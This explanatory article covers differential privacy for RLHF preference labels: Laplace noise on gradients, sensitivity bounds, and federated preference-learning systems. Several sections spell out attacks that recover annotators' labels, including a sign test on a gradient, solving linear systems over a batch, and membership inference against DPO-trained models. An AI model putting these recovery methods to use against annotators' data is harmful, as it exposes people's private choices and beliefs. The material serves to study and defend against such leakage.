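# Laplace noise on shared gradients as protection for annotators' preference labels

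## Preference labels, reward models and differential privacy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A person, called an annotator, reads a comparison, which consists of a prompt and two answers, and picks the better answer. This choice is recorded as a single bit, the preference label. Developers collect many thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They then train the language model using those scores in place of a human judge's.

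Most preference labels are harmless, but when a prompt concerns abortion, religion or a medical decision, an annotator's choice between two answers can show what they believe. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that labels on politically charged prompts can expose a person's stance or group membership, which can lead to harms such as harassment and employment discrimination. One proposed protection is for annotators to keep their labels to themselves and share only the parameter changes that training needs, with random noise from the Laplace distribution added to each change. Both the amount of protection and its effect on training can be calculated, starting from the training step.

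### From a comparison to a gradient

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that one item beats another to its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

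P(first answer preferred) = σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the margin, the reward model's score for the first answer minus its score for the second. A margin of 0 gives a 50% probability that the annotator prefers the first answer, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability. The formula is a convenient approximation of human choice. It can't represent, for instance, someone who steadily prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

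Training changes the reward model's weights so that the labels it has seen become more probable. Let y be 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 if the second. The logistic loss on one comparison is

loss = −log σ(z) if y = 1, and −log(1 − σ(z)) if y = 0

It is close to zero when the model gave the actual choice a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Now suppose that the reward model computes a score as a weighted sum of an answer's features, so that z = w·x, where w is the list of weights and x is the first answer's features minus the second's. Differentiating the loss with respect to w gives the gradient:

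gradient = (σ(z) − y) x

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w by w − η(σ(z) − y)x. If the weights are all zero, x has length 1 and η is 1, then the margin is 0, the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the annotator chose the first answer, the gradient is −0.5x and the weights become 0.5x. This raises the margin to 0.5 and the probability of the annotator's choice to 62%, and lowers the loss to 0.47. If she chose the second answer, the weights become −0.5x. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a batch of comparisons.

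### Why anyone would share gradients

A company usually collects the labels on its own servers and computes the gradients there. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* that this stops working when the preferences needed are those of ordinary users rather than hired labellers. Most users do not want to hand over their prompts and choices, and European and Californian privacy law may forbid training on them without explicit consent. Hospitals that judge answers to clinical questions and firms with confidential material have their own reasons not to pool raw labels.

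Federated learning is the usual solution. In each round of Wu and colleagues' version, the server sends the current model to a random sample of users' devices, each device trains it for a few steps on the comparisons it holds, and the server averages the resulting models. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) applies the same averaging to groups of users, who jointly train a preference predictor that can serve as a reward model. The paper reports faster convergence and somewhat better alignment scores, with fairness between groups close to that of centralised training. *APPA* (2026) builds on that predictor. Each group scores the language model's answers and sends the server those scores without sharing its preference data.

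The raw labels stay where they are, and something computed from them is sent instead. If that is a parameter change, it is called a shared gradient. A shared gradient can still reveal information about the labels, and one computed from a single comparison can expose the label outright. Noise is added to limit this. *Locally Private Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier scheme of this kind, for agents that learn from rewards in their own environments. Each agent clips its gradient, shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed size C, then adds Laplace noise of scale C/ε to every coordinate before sending it, where ε is a number that comes from differential privacy.

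### A limit on an observer's odds

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, published the definition in 2006. They called the property ε-indistinguishability; the name differential privacy came slightly later. Their setting was a trusted server that holds a database and answers questions about it with some randomness mixed in. Call the randomised procedure M. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one entry. For preference labels, that means the same prompts, the same answers and the same labels, except that one label has flipped. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

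Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The probabilities come only from M's randomness, with no assumption about how the data arose. A deterministic procedure satisfies the definition only if it gives the same output for every input.

Suppose an observer sees the output of M and wants to know which of two answers an annotator chose. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the output equal the prior odds times the ratio of the output's probability under one choice to its probability under the other. The definition caps that ratio at e^ε, so the odds can grow or shrink by a factor of at most e^ε, a bound that Jiang and colleagues prove for preference labels. An observer who starts from even odds can therefore assign a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) to either choice.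 This equals σ(ε), where σ is the same function that turns margins into probabilities.

| ε | Highest certainty from a 50% guess | Highest certainty from an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.999% |

These are upper limits that hold whatever the observer's computing power, and a real observer may do much worse. The last row matters because people who train neural networks commonly accept values of ε up to 10, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide to private machine learning. For a secret with only two possible values, a guarantee at that level rules out almost nothing. If labels are safe at ε = 10, it is because actual attacks are weak.

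The odds bound also applies only when the two datasets being compared differ in a single label. If an observer thinks that one political conviction drives all of an annotator's choices, the hypotheses "she holds it" and "she does not" correspond to datasets that differ in many labels, and e^ε no longer caps the ratio. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the 2017 journal version of the 2006 paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues state that any bound on how far an observer's beliefs move needs some assumption about those beliefs. Their example is a smoker called Alice. If a study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease, anyone who knows that Alice smokes will think her at higher risk, even if she stayed out of the study, because it would have found the same without her. Likewise, if a reward model shows that nurses prefer cautious medical answers, an observer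 can guess how a particular nurse chose. Differential privacy does not prevent that guess, but it limits how much her own label adds to it.

Differential privacy limits the ratio between an output's probabilities on two datasets that differ in one label, because a small difference between those probabilities doesn't guarantee privacy. Suppose a procedure picks one of 100,000 labels at random and publishes it with the annotator's name. Flipping any one label changes the probability of any outcome by at most 1/100,000, yet every run reveals one annotator's label. A bound on the ratio rules this procedure out, because the output "this annotator chose the first answer" has a positive probability on one dataset and zero probability on the other.

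A common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small slack δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. With δ = 1/100,000, it would allow the procedure just described even at ε = 0, so Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a δ far below one over the number of records. They add that commonly used mechanisms do not fail this catastrophically, since a looser bound still holds when the bound at ε does not. The main attraction of Laplace noise is that its guarantee is pure, meaning that δ = 0.

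A useful result requires some leakage, so ε also can't be too small. Flipping at most n labels turns any set of n labels into any other, and each flip changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is much smaller than 1/n, all datasets produce nearly the same output distribution, and nobody, including the developer, can learn much from the output.

### Sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

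How much noise does a given ε need? The answer depends on how far one label can move the quantity that someone wants to release. Let f be that quantity, a list of one or more numbers computed from the data. Its sensitivity is the largest change that a single flip can cause:

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₁, over all neighbours D and D′

The subscript 1 denotes the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. Gaussian noise, the main alternative to Laplace noise, uses the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length. Sensitivity is a worst case over all possible datasets, so it depends only on f and reveals nothing about the actual labels.

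Suppose 500 people compare the same two answers, and f counts those who chose the first. Flipping one person's choice changes the count by 1, so Δ = 1. If f instead adds up votes of +1 and −1, a flip changes the sum by 2, while removing a vote changes it by only 1. Δ therefore depends on which datasets count as neighbours, and definitions differ. Some authors, including Dwork and colleagues in the 2017 version, call two datasets neighbours if one has an extra record; in the 2006 text, neighbours differ by the replacement of one entry. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that a guarantee for replacement is about twice as strong at the same ε. The flip is the natural choice for preference labels, because the comparison stays in the data and only the answer is secret.

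The Laplace distribution with scale b has density (1/(2b))·e^(−|u|/b), which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its variance is 2b², so its standard deviation is √2·b. The 2006 paper gives the standard deviation as b, an error that the 2017 version corrects. The Laplace mechanism adds independent noise of scale b = Δ/ε to each coordinate of f(D) and releases the result.

The proof that this satisfies the definition is short. Fix any output t. The density of M(D) at t is a product, over the coordinates j, of the terms (1/2b)·exp(−|t_j − f_j(D)|/b). Divide it by the same product for D′:

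ratio = exp( Σ_j ( |t_j − f_j(D′)| − |t_j − f_j(D)| ) / b )

By the triangle inequality, each difference in the sum is at most |f_j(D) − f_j(D′)|. These bounds sum to at most Δ by the definition of sensitivity. The ratio of densities is therefore at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε because b = Δ/ε. This bound holds at every t, so integrating the densities over any set S gives the inequality in the definition of ε-differential privacy.

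The proof also shows why the noise is Laplace rather than Gaussian. The logarithm of the Laplace density falls linearly on either side of its peak, so shifting the peak by Δ changes the log-density by at most Δ/b at any point. The logarithm of the Gaussian density falls quadratically, so the effect of the same shift grows without limit with distance from the peak. Gaussian noise can therefore give a guarantee only with δ above zero.

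For the count of 500 choices, ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. The developer might publish 301.2 instead of the true 300, which is accurate enough for most purposes. At ε = 0.1 the standard deviation is 14. Neither standard deviation depends on the number of people, so the relative error shrinks as the group grows. Noise is a bigger problem for a gradient than for a count, because a gradient has many coordinates and each gets its own noise.

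By the post-processing property, further computation on the noisy output does not weaken the privacy guarantee. If M is ε-differentially private, so is M followed by any computation g on its output. The event that g(M(D)) lands in S is the same as the event that M(D) lands among the outputs that g maps into S, and the definition already bounds the probability of that event. If g uses its own random numbers, the argument holds for each value of them and therefore for the average.

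Further computation on the noisy gradients does not weaken the privacy guarantee, so a server can average them, feed them to any optimiser and publish the reward model. In *Locally Private Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, the aggregator stores several noisy gradients in a buffer and updates with all of them at once to smooth out the noise, with no loss of privacy. Cho and Sun (2026) base their whole design on this rule in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*. They add noise only while training the reward model, then use the finished model to pick the best of several answers from an unaltered language model, and the original guarantee covers the result. The rule also applies to attackers, who cannot weaken the guarantee by any computation on the output.

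The post-processing rule has two conditions. The later computation must not use the labels again, because every further use adds to the privacy loss. The noise must also stay secret, because an observer who obtains the seed of a device's random number generator can subtract it. Jiang and colleagues state the rule only for algorithms without access to the mechanism's random bits.

### What a guarantee has to specify

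The statement that a system "is differentially private with ε = 1" omits most of the interesting facts. For preference labels, it must also specify what counts as one entry, who adds the noise, and what the observer sees. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess privacy promises. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database.

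The entry, or unit of privacy, can be a single label. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) defines it this way, as do Jiang and colleagues. Both treat the prompts and answers as public. That is reasonable when a developer picks prompts from a published collection, has a model write the answers and asks annotators only to choose between them. Hiding text that anyone can download would reduce accuracy without protecting anyone. Jiang and colleagues cite a well-known set of summaries in which the prompts are public Reddit posts and a language model wrote the candidate summaries.

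Cho and Sun object that in much preference data, the label is not the only sensitive part. Their example is a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago and asks about switching drugs. The prompt contains no name, but its details together could identify the writer, and the diagnosis is far more sensitive than the choice between two replies. Such data needs record-level privacy, which covers the prompt, both answers and the label together. Jiang and colleagues accept the point and restrict their method to cases where only the preference is sensitive.

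This distinction matters for shared gradients. In Wu and colleagues' system, the comparisons come from people's own daily queries to a model on their phones. That is a strong reason to keep the data on the device, but it also means the prompts are private, so label-level privacy would be the wrong promise to make to those users. Label-level privacy suits hired annotators, or staff at several firms, who all judge prompts from the server.

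The largest of the three units is the annotator, which covers everything one person contributed. A label-level guarantee implies a weaker guarantee for the annotator. Each changed label multiplies the bound on the ratio of output probabilities by e^ε, so a guarantee of ε per label becomes kε for a person with k labels. For an annotator with 200 labels, a label-level ε of 1 becomes 200, and a bound of e^200 is too large to give any meaningful protection. An annotator-level ε of 1 for the same annotator would require a label-level ε of 0.005.

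In the central model, a trusted party collects the true labels or gradients and adds noise once, to the total. In the local model, each annotator's device adds noise before sending anything, so nobody else needs to be trustworthy. Chowdhury and colleagues observe that a local guarantee implies the central one, because whatever the server does with the noisy data is post-processing. But the local model is much less accurate. In the earlier example of 500 choices at ε = 1, a trusted party adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to the count. If each device adds that much noise to its own bit, the variances add up and the error in the count has a standard deviation of 1.4 × √500, or about 32. Reward models show a similar gap. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the extra estimation error due to privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in the local model and 1/n in the central one, where n is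 the number of labels.

Ponomareva and colleagues describe a middle way called distributed differential privacy. Each device adds only about 1/√n of the noise that the local model requires, and a cryptographic protocol or sealed hardware sums the contributions so that the server sees only the total. They prefer this to local noise wherever it is feasible, because nobody needs to see an individual gradient. This is a serious objection to adding the full Laplace noise to every shared gradient, unless the annotators cannot rely on such a protocol.

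The remaining fact is what the observer can see. This might be every gradient from every device, the total for each batch, intermediate versions of the model, the final reward model, or only its scores. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so a guarantee at one of these points also covers all the later ones, but none of the earlier ones. A guarantee that covers only the final model therefore doesn't protect an annotator from the server's operator. Developers often prove more than they need. The standard method for private training, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds noise to every batch. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the usual analysis covers the entire sequence of noisy batch gradients, even if the developer publishes only the final weights.

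### A running example

For example, a developer might freeze a language model and train only a linear scoring layer on top of it, whose 1,024 weights turn the model's 1,024 features of an answer into a score. Both Chowdhury and colleagues and Cho and Sun analyse reward models of this form. It is a simplification, since many developers train the whole network, but it is a recognised way to build a reward model with little compute, and it makes the gradient exactly the (σ(z) − y)x given above.

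The feature difference x between the two answers has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1. The developer can enforce this by scaling every answer's feature vector to a length of at most one half. Cho and Sun suggest a similar normalisation step. Without a limit on x, the gradient would also be unbounded, and no finite amount of noise would be enough to protect the labels.

Five hundred annotators judge 200 comparisons each, for a total of 100,000. Training uses batches of 500 comparisons, so one pass through the data takes 200 steps. Developers of reward models most often use a single pass, because further passes tend to overfit.

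The developer chose the prompts and the frozen model generated the answers, so the server can compute x for every comparison. It also has the current weights w, because it sent them out. Only the annotators' preference labels are private, and they total 100,000 bits.

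## How a shared gradient reveals which answer an annotator preferred

If annotators share their gradients without noise, the server in the running example can combine them with the information it already has and recover all 100,000 of those bits.

### One comparison

For a linear reward model, the gradient on one comparison is (σ(z) − y)x. For any other reward model, the chain rule gives the same formula with ∇z in place of x, where ∇z is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. Since y is either 0 or 1, the shared gradient g can only be one of two vectors:

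g = −(1 − σ(z)) ∇z if the annotator chose the first answer

g = σ(z) ∇z if she chose the second

Because σ(z) lies strictly between 0 and 1, a choice of the first answer produces a gradient that points against ∇z, and a choice of the second produces one that points along it. The server can compute ∇z itself and take the inner product:

g · ∇z = (σ(z) − y) ‖∇z‖²

The annotator chose the first answer if the result is negative and the second if it is positive. The test fails only when ∇z is zero, in which case the shared gradient is also zero and the comparison contributes nothing to training.

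For a linear reward model with weights w = (1, 0.5, −1) and a comparison with x = (0.6, 0.4, −0.2), the margin is 1, so the model gives the first answer a probability of 73%.

| Annotator's choice | σ(z) − y | Shared gradient | Inner product with x |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | −0.269 | (−0.161, −0.108, 0.054) | −0.151 |
| Second answer | 0.731 | (0.439, 0.292, −0.146) | 0.409 |

One coordinate of the gradient would be enough to reveal the annotator's preference. The first coordinate of x is positive, so a negative first coordinate in the gradient means the annotator chose the first answer.

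A training step raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other one, so the server can also apply the update to a copy of the model and check which answer gained on the other. The device can't prevent this by shuffling the answers, because swapping them reverses the signs of x and z and turns y into 1 − y, which together leave the gradient unchanged.

Clipping doesn't hide the preference either, because it only multiplies the gradient by a positive number. Rounding the gradient or dropping most of its coordinates also fails if the server knows the rule, because it can apply the same rule to both candidate vectors and see which one matches. The protection has to come from random noise large enough to make the two candidates hard to tell apart.

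The same test works on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same logistic loss, with a margin computed from the log-probabilities the language model gives to the two answers.

### A batch of comparisons

Adding up people's gradients can still reveal each person's choice. Suppose that Ann judges the comparison above and chooses the first answer. Ben judges another comparison, with x = (0.5, 0, 0.5) and a margin of 0, and chooses the second answer. The server receives only the sum of their gradients, (0.089, −0.108, 0.304). It has the x for both comparisons, so it can write this sum as a(0.6, 0.4, −0.2) + b(0.5, 0, 0.5) and solve for a and b. The middle coordinate gives 0.4a = −0.108, so a is −0.27 and Ann chose the first answer. The first coordinate then gives b = 0.5, so Ben chose the second.

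For a batch of B comparisons with average gradient G, the only unknowns are the labels y₁ to y_B. Moving everything the server knows to one side gives

Σ yᵢxᵢ = Σ σ(zᵢ)xᵢ − B·G

This is a system of linear equations with one equation per weight and one unknown per comparison. It has a unique solution if the vectors xᵢ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as comparisons. The running example has 1,024 weights and batches of 500, so one averaged gradient normally reveals all 500 labels, and the 200 steps of a pass reveal all 100,000. Small numerical errors matter little, because the server can round each solution to 0 or 1. Secure aggregation, the cryptographic summing used in the distributed scheme that Ponomareva and colleagues prefer, would therefore not protect these annotators by itself, so the scheme also needs its noise.

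The server may learn less when some of the vectors are linearly dependent. If several annotators judge the same comparison in the same batch, the sum reveals only how many of them chose the first answer, which gives away their individual labels only if they all agreed. The vectors are also dependent when one annotator compares three answers A, B and C in pairs under a linear model, because the feature difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences. However, only two of the eight possible sets of labels give the same sum, and both are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). The server can therefore still recover any consistent ranking.

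When there are more comparisons than weights, linear algebra alone no longer gives a unique answer, but the server can also use the fact that every label is 0 or 1. For example, with a single weight and feature differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, each of the eight possible sets of labels gives a different sum, so the server can recover all three labels from one number. If the feature differences point in random directions, requiring each unknown to lie between 0 and 1 usually makes the solution unique as long as the number of weights is more than half the number of comparisons. With 1,024 weights, this would usually work for batches of up to roughly 2,000 comparisons.

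The size of a gradient limits how many labels it can reveal. A gradient of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each holds 32,768 bits, so it can't determine 100,000 labels. A developer who put all the comparisons in one batch would hide most of the labels from a server that knew none beforehand. Any particular label could still be at risk, because an observer who knows the others can subtract their contribution. And a developer who trains the whole network shares millions or billions of coordinates, far more than there are comparisons in a batch.

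In a linear model, a device barely protects the labels by taking several training steps and sending only the total change in the weights. With plain gradient descent, every step on comparison i adds a multiple of xᵢ to the weights, with a positive coefficient if the annotator chose the first answer and a negative one if she chose the second. The total change is therefore a sum of multiples of the xᵢ, one per comparison, whose coefficients have these same signs. An annotator in the running example has 200 comparisons, fewer than the 1,024 weights. If their feature differences are linearly independent, the server can solve for the 200 coefficients and read the labels from their signs, without knowing the learning rate, the number of steps or their order. In a network that trains all its layers, ∇z shifts as the weights change, so this calculation becomes approximate.

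### Label recovery in classifiers

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) pointed out in *iDLG* that a similar sign test on an image classifier's gradient reveals the correct class of an image. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is that class's probability minus 1, which is negative. For every other class, the derivative is that class's probability, which is positive. The final layer has a separate row of weights for each class, so the row whose gradient points the opposite way from the others belongs to the correct class.

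The sign method recovered every label in tests on randomly initialised networks with three image collections of 10, 100 and 5,749 classes. An earlier attack, which adjusts a made-up image and label until their gradient matches the shared one, recovered 90%, 83% and 79% of the labels, respectively. The sign method's one major restriction is that it needs a separate gradient for each example.

This method doesn't require the server to know the input, whereas the test for preference labels does. A reward model scores both answers with the same weights, so an observer without the texts can't tell whether a gradient points along ∇z or against it. An observer with the texts can learn more than it could from a classifier, because it can recover every preference label in a batch exactly.

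Later attacks were not limited to single examples. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (Chen and Vikalo, 2024) considered a server that follows the protocol and receives only the result of local training. The server also has the batch size, the learning rate and the number of local passes. It uses its own small labelled dataset to estimate how much probability the model puts on wrong classes, then solves a least-squares problem for the number of examples in each class. On untrained networks, the attack recovered over 99% of labels after one local pass and at least 90% after ten. The attack's accuracy dropped as the networks improved, to about 80% once the network itself was 80% accurate, because a good model produces small gradients, which are sensitive to error.

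This attack recovers how many times each label occurs but doesn't match labels to examples. For preference labels, these counts are often useless to an attacker. If the order of the answers was random, an attacker learns nothing about an annotator's views from knowing that she chose the first answer 104 times out of 200.

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) attacked secure aggregation in *Breaking Secure Aggregation*. Their server also solves a linear system, but it doesn't have the coefficients, which are the features of the clients' images. It therefore sends each client a slightly different model, with one layer altered so that every image produces the same features, which the server has chosen in advance. The system has a unique solution when the number of clients is at most one more than the number of features. The attack recovered all labels on five image datasets, including gender labels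 for photographs of celebrities. In one of the networks, the server had to alter only 128 parameters, and the resulting gradients looked much like normal ones.

In the running example, the server doesn't need to cheat, because it already has the features of every comparison. The conditions that make these attacks hard on private photographs don't apply when annotators judge texts that came from the server.

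### When the server does not know the text

If the prompts are private because the comparisons come from users' own queries, the server has to recover the text before it can run the sign test. Whether it can realistically do so is disputed. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the attacks that rebuild training inputs from gradients and called them "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They found that reconstruction gets harder with each additional local step, works only early in training and fails against simple measures such as coarse rounding. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, ran nine attacks in a realistic federated setting and found none that could effectively breach the clients' data, even without a defence.

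Both conclusions are based mainly on images, and newer attacks on language models work better than those from before 2024. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) narrows the search for the input tokens by using the fact that a gradient is built from combinations of their embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. A further step puts the tokens in order. The attack handles batches of up to 128 texts and works even if clients train only a small set of added weights. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) also recovers meaningful text from gradients aggregated across 128 examples.

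Training only a few added weights once seemed to offer some protection, since less information leaves the device. The most common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the model and trains small matrices alongside it. One earlier attack worked on LoRA only if the batch had no more tokens than the rank of those matrices, which is typically between 1 and 64. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) removed this limit, but its attack requires the server to distribute a poisoned model. Du and colleagues consider such tampering unrealistic because clients could easily detect it. Sami and colleagues reply that users often download models without checking them, and that training runs in the background at night, when nobody is watching the loss.

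None of these attacks targets preference labels. Most work in the field tries to reconstruct inputs and treats labels as easy to obtain. For example, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), on vision models fine-tuned with LoRA, assumes that the server already has the labels. An attack on a phone user's preferences would have to recover both answers well enough to compute ∇z and then apply the sign test. This seems feasible for small batches, but that judgment is an extrapolation from two separate results.

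### What the finished model reveals

Most outsiders see only the trained model, not the gradients. They can still attempt membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) designed such an attack for preference comparisons in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*. The attacker needs the probabilities the model assigns to answers, and a reference model, ideally the version from before preference training. The attacker divides the chosen answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, then subtracts the same ratio for the rejected answer. A large difference suggests that the model was trained on this comparison.

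The researchers applied the attack to models trained with DPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model on a reward model's scores. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random comparison from the training data gets a higher attack score than a random one from outside it (0.5 for guessing).

| Model and data | DPO | PPO |
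|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, Stack Exchange answers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |

DPO adjusts the probabilities of the answers in the dataset, so each comparison directly affects the language model. In PPO the comparisons train only the reward model. The language model then learns from scores on new answers that it generates, so the original answers never enter its loss. Feng and colleagues also argue theoretically that DPO overfits more, though their argument leaves out the penalty that normally keeps the model close to its starting point. PPO's privacy advantage did not come with lower quality in their main test, where the PPO model got a higher average reward than the DPO model.

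The film-review task was to write positive text. After a fifth of a pass over the data, Mistral-7B could tell chosen from rejected answers with over 90% accuracy, so it had little need to memorise individual comparisons. How much exposure DPO causes therefore depends on how hard the task is for the model.

Later work fits the explanation for PPO. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) finds that, on mathematics problems, supervised training on the reference solutions leaves a far stronger membership trace than reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer and never uses the reference solutions. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a newer attack on DPO that computes its score from the average log-probability per token and counts a comparison as a member only if training sampled it. *Differentially Private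 Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that a membership attack like Feng and colleagues' still had some success against models fine-tuned with differential privacy.

Membership and the preference label are different secrets. In the running example, everyone may know which comparisons the annotators judged, but not which answers they preferred. Swapping the answers reverses the score's sign, so an attacker could use the sign to guess the preferred answer. But a model that has learned what most people like will favour the popular answer even on comparisons it never saw, so a correct guess would not prove that the annotator's own label leaked. Feng and colleagues did not test this way of guessing labels. Their reassuring numbers for PPO come from attacks on the language model, so they don't cover an attacker who obtains the reward model.

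The reward model in the running example is trained on about 98 labels per weight and uses each label only once, so it has little capacity to memorise individual choices. The unprotected gradients are a much greater privacy risk than the finished model.

### What federated preference systems send

Several systems that learn from preferences without collecting them send this kind of material. In FedBis, the basic version of Wu and colleagues' method, each selected device trains a "binary selector" for 30 steps and returns it to the server. The selector reads two answers and outputs A or B for the better one. Devices train on every comparison in both orders, so an attacker who only counts labels would find as many As as Bs, but this doesn't hinder an observer who knows the texts. In the summarisation experiment, which uses public Reddit posts, the server picks 5 of 53 annotators in each of 500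 rounds, so an average annotator sends about 47 updates.

FedBiscuit, the extended version, trains several selectors for groups of users with similar tastes. To form the groups, the server sends all selectors to every device and collects each selector's loss on that user's comparisons. A low loss means the user tends to agree with the people who trained that selector. The server can therefore learn something about a user's preferences without any gradient, and adding noise only to the gradients would not prevent this. Wu and colleagues write that robust measures keep other clients from inferring anything about a user's data, but they give no formal guarantee in the main text.

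Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, let each client run the whole reinforcement learning process locally, with its own feedback as part of the reward, and send only the change in the language model's weights. They describe this as significant privacy protection and say that differential privacy "could be incorporated" where an application needs formal guarantees. The sign test doesn't apply directly, because the feedback enters through a reward rather than a logistic loss on known pairs. According to *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), standard reconstruction attacks also don't transfer easily to this setting, because they can produce sequences of events that could not have happened in the client's environment. These obstacles make an attack harder but don't guarantee privacy.

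The most recent of these systems produces a personal reward model for each user. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) observe that users often give opposite labels to the same pair of answers. Clients return their updated parameters, and the server works out which preference group each client belongs to. In one experiment with four equally large groups, the averaged model agreed with users only 50% of the time because opposite preferences had cancelled out. After ten training steps on a user's own comparisons, agreement rose to 93%. Those ten steps stay on the device, but they show how quickly local training fits a model to one person's preferences, and clients send updates from the same kind of training in earlier rounds.

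The training rounds in these three papers add no noise. Their privacy depends on keeping raw data local, which can give very little protection against a server that knows the texts.

### From a label to a belief

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) argue in *Vision Paper* that preference data can be intimate, revealing political values and professional secrets. For example, they say a clinician's rating of a diagnostic answer may reflect a patient's condition, and a lawyer's may reflect privileged discussions. Du and colleagues make a similar point about labels in general, using a user's purchase history as their example. These risks are plausible, but none of these papers describes anyone being harmed because someone recovered a preference label. The experiments recovered image classes and detected training records.

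One label also rarely settles what an annotator believes, because annotators choose answers for their clarity, length or accuracy as well as for their politics. Suppose that 70% of a policy's supporters and 40% of its opponents would prefer the first of two answers about it. An observer who starts from even odds and learns for certain that an annotator chose the first answer should then put the probability that she supports the policy at 64%. Many labels from the same person can settle what she believes, and so can a single label when the two answers differ in little except the position they take. Developers who want a model to handle contested subjects well have reason to collect such comparisons.

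## Bounding one label's effect and setting the Laplace noise

The amount of noise needed to hide a preference label depends on the distance between the two gradients the label could have produced.

### The effect of flipping a label

Subtracting the gradient for a choice of the first answer from the gradient for a choice of the second cancels the model's prediction:

σ(z)∇z − (σ(z) − 1)∇z = ∇z

Flipping the label therefore changes the gradient by exactly ∇z, whatever the model currently predicts. Jiang and colleagues derive the same result for DPO and note that it follows from the form of the loss, so it holds for any network architecture.

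The noise has to cover the same distance at the end of training as at the start, even though the gradients shrink as the model improves. Suppose the model gives the first answer a probability of 99% and the annotator chose it. Her gradient is −0.01∇z. If she had chosen the second answer, it would have been 0.99∇z. The two gradients differ by ∇z, as they would at any other probability. Without noise, the sign test works as well on a small gradient as on a large one, so a label that the model has already learned is no safer.

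For the same reason, a device must not scale the noise to the length of its own gradient. In this example, it would add 99 times as much noise for one choice as for the other, and the amount of noise would reveal the label. It can safely scale the noise to the length of ∇z, which doesn't depend on the label.

In the linear reward model, ∇z is x, so flipping a label changes its gradient by x, whose ℓ2 norm is at most 1. The sum over a batch also changes by x, because the other 499 gradients stay the same.

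### Clipping and the factor of two

In a network that trains all its layers, the length of ∇z has no fixed limit, so developers have to clip the gradient. DP-SGD does this by shrinking any gradient longer than C to length C.

Many analyses then use C as the sensitivity. For example, *LAP2* (Mohammady, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding Laplace noise of scale b to gradients with an ℓ1 norm of at most C keeps the logarithm of the probability ratio at or below C/b. The proof compares data with and without one example. Removing an example takes away a gradient with an ℓ1 norm of at most C, so the sum changes by at most C.

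Flipping a label has a larger effect, because it replaces a gradient with one that points the opposite way. Suppose ∇z has length 10, C is 1, and the model gives each answer a probability of 50%. Before clipping, the two possible gradients are −5u and 5u, where u is the unit vector along ∇z. After clipping, they are −u and u, which are 2 apart. In general, a flip can move a clipped gradient by up to 2C, or by up to the length of ∇z if that is smaller.

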